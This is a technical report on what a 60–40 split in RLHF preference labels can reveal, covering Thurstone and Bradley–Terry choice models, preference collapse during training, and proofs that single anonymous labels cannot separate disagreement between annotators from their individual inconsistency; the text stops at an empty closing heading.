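# Disagreement between people or inconsistency within them: reading a 60–40 split in human preference labels

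## What does a 60–40 split in preference labels record?

A preference label records one person's choice between two answers to the same prompt. Developers of language models collect many such labels and train their models on them to make the kinds of answers people choose more likely. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the people who give the labels are called annotators. Two annotators who see the same pair of answers often choose differently. When 60 out of 100 annotators pick one answer and 40 pick the other, the labels on that pair have a 60–40 split.

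The hundred people may split 60–40 because they want different things, and each would make the same choice again next week. Or they may all lean slightly towards the same answer but choose inconsistently, in which case next week's dissenters would not be the same forty people. The split may also come from a mixture of the two, and what a developer should do about it depends a good deal on the cause.

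Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference labels and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Lambert says RLHF is now one part of a longer tuning process and works mainly on style and on subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People may well differ on these.

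Annotators often disagree about the same example. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) cites disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two early RLHF projects, both of which used trained labelers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that more than 30% of the examples in two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, contain disagreement, and that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Yet the major public datasets either have one annotator per example or merge several labels into one consensus label. They therefore don't show the split on a given pair, although it is presumably still present across similar prompts, where some annotators chose one kind of answer and some the other.

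### From choices to scores

This report uses an example from Xiao and colleagues throughout. The prompt is "Please suggest a drink"; one answer recommends coffee and the other tea. An annotator picks the winner, and the dataset records the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer, but not how strongly the annotator felt or how long the choice took.

Turning many such records into a score for each answer requires a theory of how scores produce choices. The oldest one still in use comes from Louis L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he starts from the fact that an observer who compares the same two things on different occasions does not always give the same verdict, and concludes that a thing's felt value fluctuates within the same person. In his model, the coffee answer has an average felt value S₁ and the tea answer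 has an average of S₂. On any one occasion, each answer's felt value varies around its average with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the person chooses the answer whose felt value is higher at that moment.

What decides the choice is the difference between the two momentary values. This difference also follows a normal distribution, whose mean is the gap S₁ − S₂, and coffee wins whenever the difference is above zero. The share of choices for coffee is therefore the area under the curve to the right of zero. If that area is 60%, probability tables put the mean 0.253 standard deviations above zero. Thurstone's law is this conversion written as an equation:

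S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the figure from the tables (0.253 for a 60% share), σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the two felt values, and r is the correlation between their fluctuations. The correlation is positive if, for example, a generous mood raises both values, and negative if a good item makes the other look worse by contrast. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference. In the simplest version, which Thurstone calls Case V, the two spreads are equal and r is zero, so the gap between the average values is 1.4142 · x₁₂ in units of a single answer's spread. For a 60–40 split that is about 0.36. The two bell curves overlap heavily, so a 60% share means the average difference is small relative to the fluctuation around it.

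Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, invert the same relation to give the probability of choosing a over b as Φ((f_a − f_b)/√(2σ²)). Here f is an item's average value, σ² is the variance of the noise on each item, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into an area under the normal curve.

Most reward models use a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry popularized it in the 1950s. Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, treat the two as members of one family. In every member an item has a fixed strength plus random noise, and the item with the highest total wins; only the shape of the noise varies. Normal noise gives Thurstone's original model. Noise with a "double-exponential" distribution, which is somewhat lopsided, gives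 the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. A 60% share for A now means r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) = 0.405. The number differs from Thurstone's 0.253 chiefly because the unit differs. The difference between two such noise terms has a standard deviation of about 1.81, so the Bradley–Terry gap amounts to roughly 0.22 standard deviations. For a split as mild as this one the choice of formula hardly matters.

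Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. For a single pair, suppose d is the score gap and σ(d) is the formula's probability for A. With 60% of labels for A, the average loss is −0.6 · ln σ(d) − 0.4 · ln(1 − σ(d)), and its slope is σ(d) − 0.6. The slope is zero when the formula gives A a 60% chance, at d = 0.405. The forty labels for tea therefore keep the gap from growing larger, and a reward model that fits perfectly preserves the split as the gap between the two scores.

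With more than two answers, a perfect fit may not exist. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats the share for each pair as the learning target and examines when Bradley–Terry scores can represent those shares. Suppose that 60% choose A over B and 60% choose B over C. The score gaps add up, so the odds multiply, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the model predicts a 69% share for A over C. If the annotators split evenly between A and C, no set of scores reproduces all three results. Any model that gives each answer a single score has this limitation, whether the annotators disagree with one another or are individually inconsistent.

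### From scores to a trained model

Xiao and colleagues ask what happens to a narrow majority once training begins. They take a pair on which 51% of labelers prefer the first answer, and assume that the reward model reflects this accurately. The score gap is then ln(51/49), or 0.040. Let p be the probability that the language model gives the first answer. The expected score is

p · r_A + (1 − p) · r_B = r_B + 0.040 · p

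which grows steadily with p. At p = 0.5 the model earns 0.020 above the lower score, and at p = 1 it earns 0.040. Nothing in the objective rewards giving the second answer even occasionally, and so the best policy is to give the first one every time.

Their first proposition is that a model that maximizes expected score, with no other term in the objective, gives a top-scoring answer with probability one. They call the proof almost trivial, since a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest value. The result assumes that the language model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the exact maximum. Real training falls short of both assumptions, but it still clearly pushes the model toward the top-scoring answer, whatever the size of the majority.

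| Split in the labels | Thurstone gap (standard deviations of the difference) | Bradley–Terry score gap | Answers after pure score maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 100–0 |
| 60–40 | 0.253 | 0.405 | 100–0 |
| 75–25 | 0.674 | 1.099 | 100–0 |
| 90–10 | 1.282 | 2.197 | 100–0 |

In practice, developers maximize the score minus a penalty for moving away from the language model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is mainly there to keep the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, multiplied by a strength β. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β).

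If the starting model answers coffee and tea equally often and β is 1, the trained model answers coffee 60% of the time, matching the split in the labels. With the same β, a model that starts at 90% coffee ends at 93%, and one that starts at 10% ends at only 14%, even though coffee is the majority's choice. With an even start but a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the trained model answers coffee 98% of the time. The final proportions therefore depend heavily on the starting model and on a setting the developer picks, neither of which depends on the annotators.

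Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided starting models are in practice by generating pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, and comparing the model's probabilities for the two. One answer's share of the pair's combined probability was very often close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward model's preferences on the same pairs were much more even. They suspect that differences in length cause this, because the probability of a text shrinks with every added word. When the starting model is this lopsided, the usual penalty can make the trained model almost completely one-sided in another way. They call this preference collapse and propose a different penalty to prevent it.

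### Thurstone's two cases

None of this requires saying what the 60% is a percentage of. Thurstone specified it more carefully than much of the later practice has. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* distinguishes five cases, and the last three are simplifications that make the arithmetic easier. The distinction that matters for preference labels is between Case I and Case II.

In Thurstone's Case I, a single observer compares each pair many times, so a 60–40 split means the observer preferred one item on 60% of occasions. The spread of felt value is the fluctuation within that person. It is normal by definition, because Thurstone defines the scale of felt value as the spacing that makes one observer's fluctuations normal.

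In Case II, each person in a group judges each pair once, so the 60% is now a percentage of people. Thurstone applies the same equation, but he notes that the normal distribution becomes a real assumption, because the scale cannot be defined to fit both one person's fluctuations and a crowd's differences. He thinks the assumption is probably safe for lifted weights. He is less certain about the excellence of handwriting or English compositions, but accepts it there for practical purposes, provided the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of a specimen.

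In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone asked 266 students at the University of Chicago which of two crimes was more serious, for all 171 pairs that can be formed from nineteen offenses. They were told to underline one of each pair, even if the two seemed equally serious and they had to guess. A label from someone who has no preference but must choose is a forced tie, and most modern labels also come from interfaces that make people choose. Thurstone derives his equation by imagining one subject who goes through the list many times, judging an offense sometimes a little more harshly than usual and sometimes more leniently. He then applies the equation to one set of judgments from each of 266 people, a transfer he calls "a weak point in the argument."

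His defense is that the scale fits the data. From the finished scale he computed that 83% of the students should rate seduction worse than forgery, and 82% had done so. Predictions for other pairs were off by 6 or 7 points, a few by 8 or 9. This is decent evidence that a bell curve describes the pooled judgments, but it doesn't show whether the spread comes from differences between students or inconsistency within them. The pooled proportions would fit just as well if every student had a perfectly fixed opinion, opinions varied from student to student, and moderate opinions were more common than extreme ones. Each student marked each pair once, so we can't tell from the proportions alone whether the same student would have marked it the same way a month later.

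Thurstone's proviso about curious splits wouldn't settle the matter either. It rules out a group with two hostile camps, whose opinions would form two humps instead of one. But a group with mild, fixed differences of opinion that form a single hump passes the test, and those differences are just as real as a division into camps.

Thurstone used σ, the spread of a specimen's bell curve, to mean different things in two 1927 papers. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* uses it for the variation in how one observer perceives a specimen on different occasions. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* draws the same curve for a handwriting specimen but explains the spread as variation among several hundred judges, so a wide curve means that they see the specimen's excellence very differently.

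The same ambiguity appears in reward modeling. The labels come from many annotators, usually one label per person per pair, which is the situation of Case II, but explanations of the formula tend to describe Case I. Simpson and Gurevych, for instance, introduce the noise term to account for labeling errors or variations in one user's choices over time. They also criticize earlier methods for crowds, arguing that differences between users are not random but reflect personal preferences for particular items. Their own model gives each user a personal deviation from a shared consensus. A standard reward model cannot represent such deviations because it gives each answer one score for everybody.

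### Two readings and three corrections

Applied to the hundred people who chose between coffee and tea, the two cases give two readings of the same figure.

On the first reading, sixty people want the coffee answer and forty want the tea answer, and each person would make the same choice if shown the pair again. This is stable disagreement between people, so no one in the group chooses coffee 60% of the time.

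On the second reading, all hundred people have the same mild preference for coffee, and each would choose it about six times in ten. If they were shown the pair again, about sixty would choose coffee, but not the same sixty. This variation in one person's choices when the same pair is repeated is called choice noise. Here the 60% describes each person's choices.

Most real splits may well combine disagreement between people with inconsistency within them, with some people firm, others wavering and a few who do not care. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that ordinary anonymous labels, in which people must pick a side, are compatible with either reading and with a range of mixtures.

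A developer can respond to the split in three ways. Under collapse, the trained model always gives the highest-scoring answer, so everyone who asks for a drink gets coffee. Pure score maximization leads to collapse by default, but a developer may also choose it because they think coffee is the better answer on average. Under matching, the model gives each answer as often as people chose it, so it picks coffee in 60% of conversations and tea in 40%, at random. Under personalization, the model gives each user, or each kind of user, the answer they prefer. Personalization requires information about the user, which a pooled 60–40 count doesn't contain.

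## Why can one label per person not tell disagreement from noise?

Even a hundred thousand labels cannot show whether a 60–40 split comes from disagreement or noise if each person labels the pair once and the labels are anonymous. Saravanan and colleagues prove this in a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their experiments use only simulated annotators, but the proof needs little more than averages and variances, and a reader can check it by hand.

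### Three numbers behind a split

If we code a label for coffee as +1 and a label for tea as −1, the average label in a 60–40 split is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

If we could ask one annotator about the same pair many times, each time as if it were new to her, she might prefer coffee on some occasions, tea on others, and neither on the rest. Let m be the share of occasions on which she prefers coffee minus the share on which she prefers tea, and let a be the share on which she has no preference. Someone who always prefers coffee has m = 1, someone who always prefers tea has m = −1, and someone who never has a preference has m = 0 and a = 1. Since she has a preference on a share 1 − a of occasions, m must lie between −(1 − a) and 1 − a.

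When she has no preference, she still has to choose a label, and the model treats her choice as a fair coin toss. These choices cancel out in the long run, so m is also the average of the labels she would give.

Each person has her own m and a. Three numbers describe the group:

- μ is the average of m across people, or how far the group leans toward coffee.
- τ is the variance of m across people, or the stable disagreement. It equals the average of m² minus μ².
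- α is the average of a, or the share of answers that are really "no preference".

The variance of the labels themselves is 1 − μ², or 0.96 for every 60–40 split. τ is only the part of that variance that comes from differences between people. The rest comes from people's own inconsistency, including their coin tosses. The split fixes the total but does not determine how much comes from each source.

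### Three populations with the same split

If the 60–40 split comes entirely from choice noise, everyone chooses coffee with probability 0.6, so m is 0.2 for each person and τ is 0.

If the split is all stable disagreement, people fall into two camps, with m equal to either +1 or −1. Then m² is always 1, so τ = 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and all the variance lies between people.

Finally, suppose 20% of people always choose coffee, and the other 80% have no preference and toss a coin. Half the tosses land on coffee, so coffee gets 20% + 40% = 60% of the labels. Tea gets the other 40%, although nobody prefers it. Here α is 0.8, the average of m² is 0.2, and τ = 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16.

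| Population | Labels for coffee | μ | τ | α | Two different annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waverers | 60% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| Two camps | 60% | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0 | 48% |
| Mostly indifferent | 60% | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 48% |

The last column is the between-person disagreement rate, the chance that two different annotators choose differently on the same pair. It is 48% for the waverers, the two camps and the mostly indifferent population, so it can't distinguish them. Two waverers disagree when one chooses coffee and the other tea, which has probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. With two camps, two people disagree when they come from opposite camps, which has the same probability. In the mostly indifferent population, two firm coffee drinkers never disagree, and any other two people disagree half the time because at least one of them is a coin-tosser. Only 4% of pairings consist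 of two firm coffee drinkers, so the overall rate is half of the remaining 96%, or 48%.

If each person gives one label, coded +1 or −1 with mean μ, two randomly chosen annotators disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. This probability depends only on how lopsided the split is, so it can't show whether the split comes from disagreement between people or inconsistency within them.

### Which populations fit a given split

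The theorem of Saravanan and colleagues gives the full set of possibilities. A population with stable disagreement τ and no-preference share α can produce a lean of μ exactly when

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

For a 60–40 split, α can be anything up to 0.8, and τ can be anything up to 0.96 − α. Plotted with α on one axis and τ on the other, these limits enclose a four-sided region, and the three populations above are at three of its corners. At the fourth corner, each person has no preference on 80% of occasions and prefers coffee on the other 20%.

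The first half of the proof shows that no population can fall outside the limits. For each person, |m| ≤ 1 − a, and averaging over everyone gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² ≤ |m| ≤ 1 − a. The average of m² is therefore at most 1 − α, and subtracting μ² gives the limit on τ.

The second half shows that every point within the limits belongs to some population. For example, when α = 0.3 and μ = 0.2, the population could consist of identical people, each of whom prefers coffee on 45% of occasions, prefers tea on 25% and has no preference on 30%. They all have the same m, so τ is 0. Alternatively, 45% of people could always prefer coffee, 25% always prefer tea and 30% never have a preference, which gives the largest possible τ, 1 − 0.3 − 0.04 = 0.66. Both populations produce 60% coffee labels, because half of the 30% with no preference are labelled coffee. Mixing the two populations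 in different proportions gives every τ in between, such as 0.33 for an equal mixture.

| Split | μ | Largest possible α | Largest possible τ (when α = 0) | Between-person disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.9996 | 50% |
| 60–40 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 48% |
| 75–25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| 90–10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 18% |
| 100–0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A more lopsided split limits how much disagreement or inconsistency there can be, but only unanimous labels rule out both. A 90–10 split could come from a population in which a tenth of people firmly want the minority answer, or from one in which everybody chooses the majority answer nine times out of ten.

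The researchers checked the algebra with simulations. In one, they held μ at 0.4, built 143 populations spread across the permitted region, and drew 100,000 anonymous labels from each. The estimated split was essentially the same for every population. They did not collect any human labels or fit a reward model, so the paper offers no evidence on where real splits fall within the region.

Even if τ were known, it would need interpreting, because it reflects any stable difference between people, not just differences in taste. For example, some annotators may always read "Please suggest a drink" as a request for something to have before bed, and so choose tea. They would count toward τ as much as people who dislike coffee.

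### Why no test can choose between them

Suppose a test takes any number of anonymous labels and returns either "waverers" or "two camps". In both populations the labels are independent draws with a 60% chance of coffee, so the test must return "two camps" equally often for each. If it does so 30% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time about waverers and 70% of the time about two camps. The two error rates add up to 100% for any test, so the larger is always at least 50%, which is the error rate of a coin toss.

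This corollary also applies to decisions. If a developer should respond one way to waverers and another way to two camps, any rule based only on one label per person will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the two cases. A rule such as "personalize whenever the minority exceeds 35%" is consistent, but it personalizes for waverers as often as for two camps.

A developer can still have a well-founded opinion about which explanation is right, but it has to come from something other than the labels. For example, people's differences over drinks are plausibly more lasting than their differences over which of two proofs is correct. If the developer thinks two camps are three times as likely as waverers before seeing a 60–40 split, they should still think so afterward, because both populations make the split equally probable.

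With one label per person, adding annotators makes the estimate of μ more precise but gives no information about τ. The standard error on the 60% is about 5 percentage points with 100 labels and about half a point with 10,000. Counting votes within small groups doesn't help either. If ten new annotators label the pair, the chance that exactly six choose coffee is 25% in all three populations, and the chance of any other count is also the same in all three.

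Labeling more pairs of answers doesn't solve the problem either. The model doesn't restrict how a person's m on one pair relates to her m on another, and Saravanan and colleagues show that any set of permitted values, one for each pair, can occur together in a single population. Real people's choices are probably correlated across prompts, so someone who picks the shorter answer once may tend to pick it again. But detecting this requires knowing which labels came from the same person, which anonymous data doesn't record.

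τ depends on the average of m². A single label is +1 or −1, so its square is always 1, no matter who gave it or how sure they were. Estimating the average of m² takes the product of two labels from the same person, so repeat labels can separate disagreement from noise, which adding more single-label annotators cannot do.

Public datasets often come close to the situation the theorem describes. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how much the choice of annotators affects results, could not use two of the datasets it tried. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people ever rate the same item. HelpSteer2, in the form the study tried, has combined scores for each answer but no annotator identities. The study used MultiPref, which has two labels from crowdworkers and two from screened experts on each of 10,461 comparisons. Such data can show that experts and crowdworkers tend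 to prefer different answers. But within either group, two labels from two people show only how often people disagree with each other, which is the split in another form.

### Why a better-fitted reward model does not help

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what a reward model can learn from preference labels. The model is trained on the answers as well as the labels, but its target is still the share of choices for each pair. For coffee and tea, that share is 60%, whether people disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent.

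They then prove that the usual Bradley–Terry training loss is the sum of a constant that doesn't depend on the scores and a term proportional to the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and those the scores imply. Training can reduce only the second term, which reaches zero when the model reproduces every probability exactly.

For the single pair of drinks, the constant is 0.673, the loss of a model that gives coffee exactly 60%. A model that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.693. The best achievable loss is 0.673 and the best score gap is 0.405 whether people waver, fall into two camps or are mostly indifferent. A high remaining loss therefore shows that the labels are hard to predict, but not which of these is the cause.

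Sometimes a reward model fits badly and a more flexible one would fit better. The same researchers trained Bradley–Terry models on two kinds of synthetic data, only one of which the models' scores could represent exactly. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was about 2.8 percentage points on that kind and 6.6 on the other. A model without the Bradley–Terry restriction might close that gap, but it would only get closer to the true shares for each pair, and the data can't reveal anything beyond those shares.

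Some newer reward models predict a spread for each answer as well as an average, which could help them distinguish a pair of nearly equal answers from a pair that sharply divides people. A Bradley–Terry model can't make this distinction because it can record a divided response only by making the gap between two scores smaller. However, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that preference labels alone do not determine both the averages and the spreads. The predicted probability depends on the gap between the averages divided by the combined spread, as in Thurstone's equation, so multiplying every average and every spread by the same positive number changes none of the predictions. For example, a gap of 0.253 with a combined spread of 1 and a gap of 2.53 with a combined spread of 10 both give 60%.

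They solve this problem by adding coarse ratings of individual answers, which determine the scale. But a spread recovered this way would still combine differences between people with fluctuations within each person, much as Thurstone's σ did.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) assume that users fall into types, each with its own rewards. They prove that, without information about the annotators, no M-estimator can consistently estimate how much the reward gap between two answers varies across types. An M-estimator is any method that picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the data, which includes maximum likelihood and hence standard reward model training. An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grows.

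The limit also appears in work with human labels. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses HelpSteer3, a public dataset with several annotators per pair, to test whether strong judgments by some annotators predict that another annotator, whose vote the researchers set aside, will choose the same side. This is a sensible check on whether the strength of a judgment means anything, but as the paper acknowledges, it cannot separate a larger reward gap from one that is larger only relative to the noise, because nobody observes the true gap or the true noise.

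### Forced ties can hide the majority as well

So far the labels have at least revealed μ. That depends on the assumption that people with no preference toss a fair coin, which Saravanan and colleagues chose because it gives anonymous labels their best chance. If forced ties favor one side, the average label is no longer μ but

μ + cα,

where c is the average label that people give when they have no preference. It is 0 for a fair coin and 1 if they always choose coffee.

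Suppose that 60% of annotators have no preference, and that three-quarters of them click on coffee because it appears first on the screen. This gives c = 0.5 and adds 45 points to coffee's share of the labels. Suppose also that 15% of all annotators prefer coffee and the remaining 25% prefer tea. Coffee gets 15 + 45 = 60% of the labels, although more people prefer tea.

If nobody knows how the undecided choose, a 60–40 split for coffee over tea fits any true lean (the share who want coffee minus the share who want tea) from −0.4 to 0.6. The lean is −0.4 if 40% of people want tea, nobody wants coffee, and everyone else clicks on coffee out of habit. It is 0.6 if 60% want coffee, nobody wants tea, and everyone else clicks on tea. Both extremes are far-fetched, but a modest bias among the undecided is plausible, and when the split is narrow, a small bias can reverse the majority.

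How much this matters depends on how common forced ties are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from stable preferences, to weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, to responses with no preference behind them. It adds that the field does not yet have tools to tell where in this range a given label falls.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) let annotators declare ties when comparing pairs for aesthetic quality. One annotator never declared a tie, while another declared one in 25.7% of comparisons. Annotators who declared more ties also agreed less with the consensus, which the paper interprets as a sign that excessive ties obscure real differences in quality. Ties may therefore reflect a person's habits as well as their indifference. These were aesthetic judgments, not choices between a chatbot's answers, but they suggest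 that forcing a choice can hide many ties for some annotators and none for others.

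## If the split is noise, why give everyone the same answer?

Suppose the 60–40 split over coffee and tea is pure choice noise. Thurstone's conversion then puts coffee's average value 0.253 standard deviations above tea's for everyone. Nobody has a standing preference for tea, and if the forty people who chose it saw the pair again, about twenty-four of them would choose coffee.

A model that always recommends coffee gives every user the answer she values more on average. A model that matches the split recommends tea in 40% of conversations. Each tea recommendation is worth 0.253 standard deviations less to the user, so the average loss is 0.4 × 0.253 = 0.101 standard deviations per conversation. If 40% of users really preferred tea, their gains would offset some of this loss, but here no user does.

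Personalization does no better if it relies on one label per person. The sixty who chose coffee get coffee, and the forty who chose tea get tea. The average loss is again 0.101, but it now falls entirely on the forty, who each lose 0.253 in every conversation because of one passing choice. The group's labels are a better guide to what any one person wants than that person's own label. A single label points to the answer the person values more 60% of the time, while the majority of a hundred such labels does so about 97% of the time.

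| Rule | Who gets tea | Average loss per conversation | Chance that a user gets the answer she would choose at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Nobody | 0 | 60% |
| Matching | Everyone, 40% of the time | 0.101 | 52% |
| Personalization from one label | The 40 who chose tea, always | 0.101 | 52% |

The last column matters if the fluctuations are passing moods rather than mistakes, because then someone who picks tea on Tuesday really does want tea that day. A model that always gave her the drink she wanted at that moment would beat collapse by about 0.285 standard deviations. Matching doesn't achieve this gain, because its random draws are unrelated to her mood. A developer who wants the gain could have the model ask what she feels like, or suggest both drinks.

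### What the score gap measures

The fitted gap depends on the size of the fluctuations as well as on the two averages. If the annotators worked more carefully and their fluctuations halved, the gap would double to 0.506 and 69% of them would choose coffee. If they hurried and the fluctuations doubled, the gap would halve and only 55% would. Everyone's preferences are the same in all these cases, and nobody wants tea. Yet a matching model would recommend tea 31%, 40% or 45% of the time, depending on how carefully the annotators worked.

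So the gap measures how hard the two answers are to tell apart. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) tested this relation. In its first experiment, 103 participants in Zurich chose between two lotteries in each of 37 pairs, seeing every pair four times but never twice in a row. The researchers used each person's choices on 20 other pairs to estimate their taste for risk, and from that how differently they valued the two lotteries in each of the 37 pairs. Choices were less consistent when the two lotteries were closer in value. Almost every participant was inconsistent on at least one pair, but in 81% of cases a participant picked the same lottery all four times.

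Without a KL penalty, collapse depends only on which answer scores higher. With one, the size of the gap matters too. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to put the answers in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true scores has the same top answer. The order of the average scores is right for everyone if the randomness is all within people, but wrong for some annotators if they stably differ.

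### Does a gap this small matter?

A tenth of a standard deviation is small, and the loss from matching stays small at every split. It is 0.012 at 51–49, peaks at about 0.17 near 77–23, and falls to 0.128 at 90–10. The loss is small at narrow splits because the two answers are nearly equal, and at lopsided splits because a matching model seldom gives the worse one. A developer with another reason to vary the answers can therefore do so with little loss. But the loss being small is not itself a reason to accept it, and collapse avoids it with no downside.

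A gap in quality that is small relative to the noise can still be important. Suppose the two answers are proofs, one of which contains a subtle mistake. Each annotator spots the mistake on one reading in five and otherwise picks at random, so 20% + 40% = 60% of the labels favor the correct proof. This is the same split as the one over drinks, because it depends on how often annotators notice the mistake, not on how much it matters. A model that matches the split would give users the flawed proof 40% of the time, and a user who relies on it could lose a great deal.

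### People who choose differently on purpose

The argument so far is based on the assumption that people's inconsistency is unintended. But some people may want a mixture of answers, in which case the variation in their labels reflects that preference and isn't noise.

The best-known evidence comes from Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, a manuscript published as a journal article in 2017. They paid 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles to choose between lotteries. Some questions had an obviously better option, while others were hard, such as choosing between a lottery with a 75% chance of 38 tokens and a 25% chance of 77, and one with equal chances of 16 or 94. In the first part, each question came up three times, far apart and without warning. In a later part, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance.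 The experimenters paid for only one randomly chosen round across the two parts, so nobody could collect both lotteries.

When the repeats were spaced out, 90% of the students changed their choice on at least one question. When the repeats were announced and came in a row, 71% did, almost always on hard questions, and between 33% and 48% switched on any single hard question. The students could also pay one token (five cents) to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. Most of those who switched during the consecutive repeats said afterwards that they had done it on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify, and none called it a mistake. They took a median of 7 seconds over the first showing of a hard question in the consecutive part and 2 seconds over each repeat, which looks more like carrying out a plan than thinking again.

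The same behavior appeared in shorter experiments, each with one question asked three times in a row. Half of the 26 students answering a lottery question with stakes ten times higher switched answers, as did 34% of the 47 choosing between earlier and later payments and 42% of the 57 dividing money among themselves and two others.

*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) provides a purely mathematical theory of such behavior, with no experiment. A person in the model has a stable ranking of lotteries, considers every mixture of the available options, and picks the mixture whose final outcomes she likes best. She randomizes to reach a combination that no single option offers, not because she enjoys randomness itself.

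An example with drinks shows how this could produce a 60–40 split. Suppose someone cares about staying alert and about sleeping well, can't decide which matters more, and judges every plan by the lower of its two expected scores. Coffee scores 4 for alertness and 0 for sleep, and tea scores 0 and 6, so the lower score of either drink alone is 0. If she has coffee with probability 0.6 and tea otherwise, her expected scores are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, and any other mixture lowers one of them. If all hundred annotators were like her, the split would be 60–40 and stable disagreement would be zero. Matching would give each of them the mixture she wants, while collapse would always give her the same drink and leave her with a lower score of 0.

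Her choices would differ from ordinary noise if a third option appeared. Suppose juice scores 2.3 on both counts. When all three drinks are available, she ignores juice because mixing coffee and tea is better. If tea runs out, she switches to juice, and her chance of choosing coffee drops from 60% to zero. In standard noise models, removing one option can never make another less likely. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that people who randomize for the reasons in their model must break this rule somewhere, but this can't be seen from a single pair of answers. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (Fosgerau and Rehbeck, 2023) uses a class of models that covers both random shocks and a wish to randomize, so choice shares alone may not be enough to tell which is present.

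Researchers dispute how much ordinary inconsistency comes from this motive. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people sometimes randomize when the option is explicit, but they doubt that this explains why people waver. They point out that the hard questions in the 2015 experiment also had the closest expected values, differing by at most 7.25 tokens, compared with 15 to 60 for the easy ones. In their own first experiment, participants could choose an urn that gave each lottery a set chance, in steps of a quarter. If people varied their repeated choices to produce the mixture they wanted, the proportions in those choices should have matched the urns they picked, but a statistical test rejected that. In a later experiment, 221 participants could choose a coin toss that cost money. They did so only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never did.

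Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, also find persistent inconsistency, but say that task difficulty does not explain it. They link the inconsistency to conflicts between striking features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, charged subjects a small fee to choose a specific option but let them choose randomly for free. Most subjects knowingly left some choices to chance. This shows that people will accept randomness, though someone close to indifferent between the options might do so just to save the fee.

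Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the 2015 design while tracking mouse movements. They found that 84% of participants answered inconsistently when repeats of a question were spaced apart, and 65% did when the repeats came in a row. The cursor's path became much straighter after the first of several consecutive repeats but not across spaced ones, which they take as a sign that participants planned their consecutive answers. With spaced repeats, 24% of participants were inconsistent even on questions where one lottery was plainly better, so randomizing gained them nothing.

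Annotators usually label a pair without expecting to see it again, which is closer to the spaced condition, where the case for a deliberate motive is weaker. They also don't have to consume what they choose, so they have little reason to hedge. The type of choice seems to matter too. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, a survey by Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), describes an experiment in which about a third of participants chose a coin toss between two ways of sharing money with someone else, but only 6% did so when both options were goods for themselves. The survey presents the wish to randomize as one cause of inconsistency, alongside changing preferences and mistakes, which seems the safest reading. People do sometimes randomize deliberately, but that is weak evidence that a 60–40 split in labels records a wish for a 60–40 mixture.

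### A user who comes back every evening

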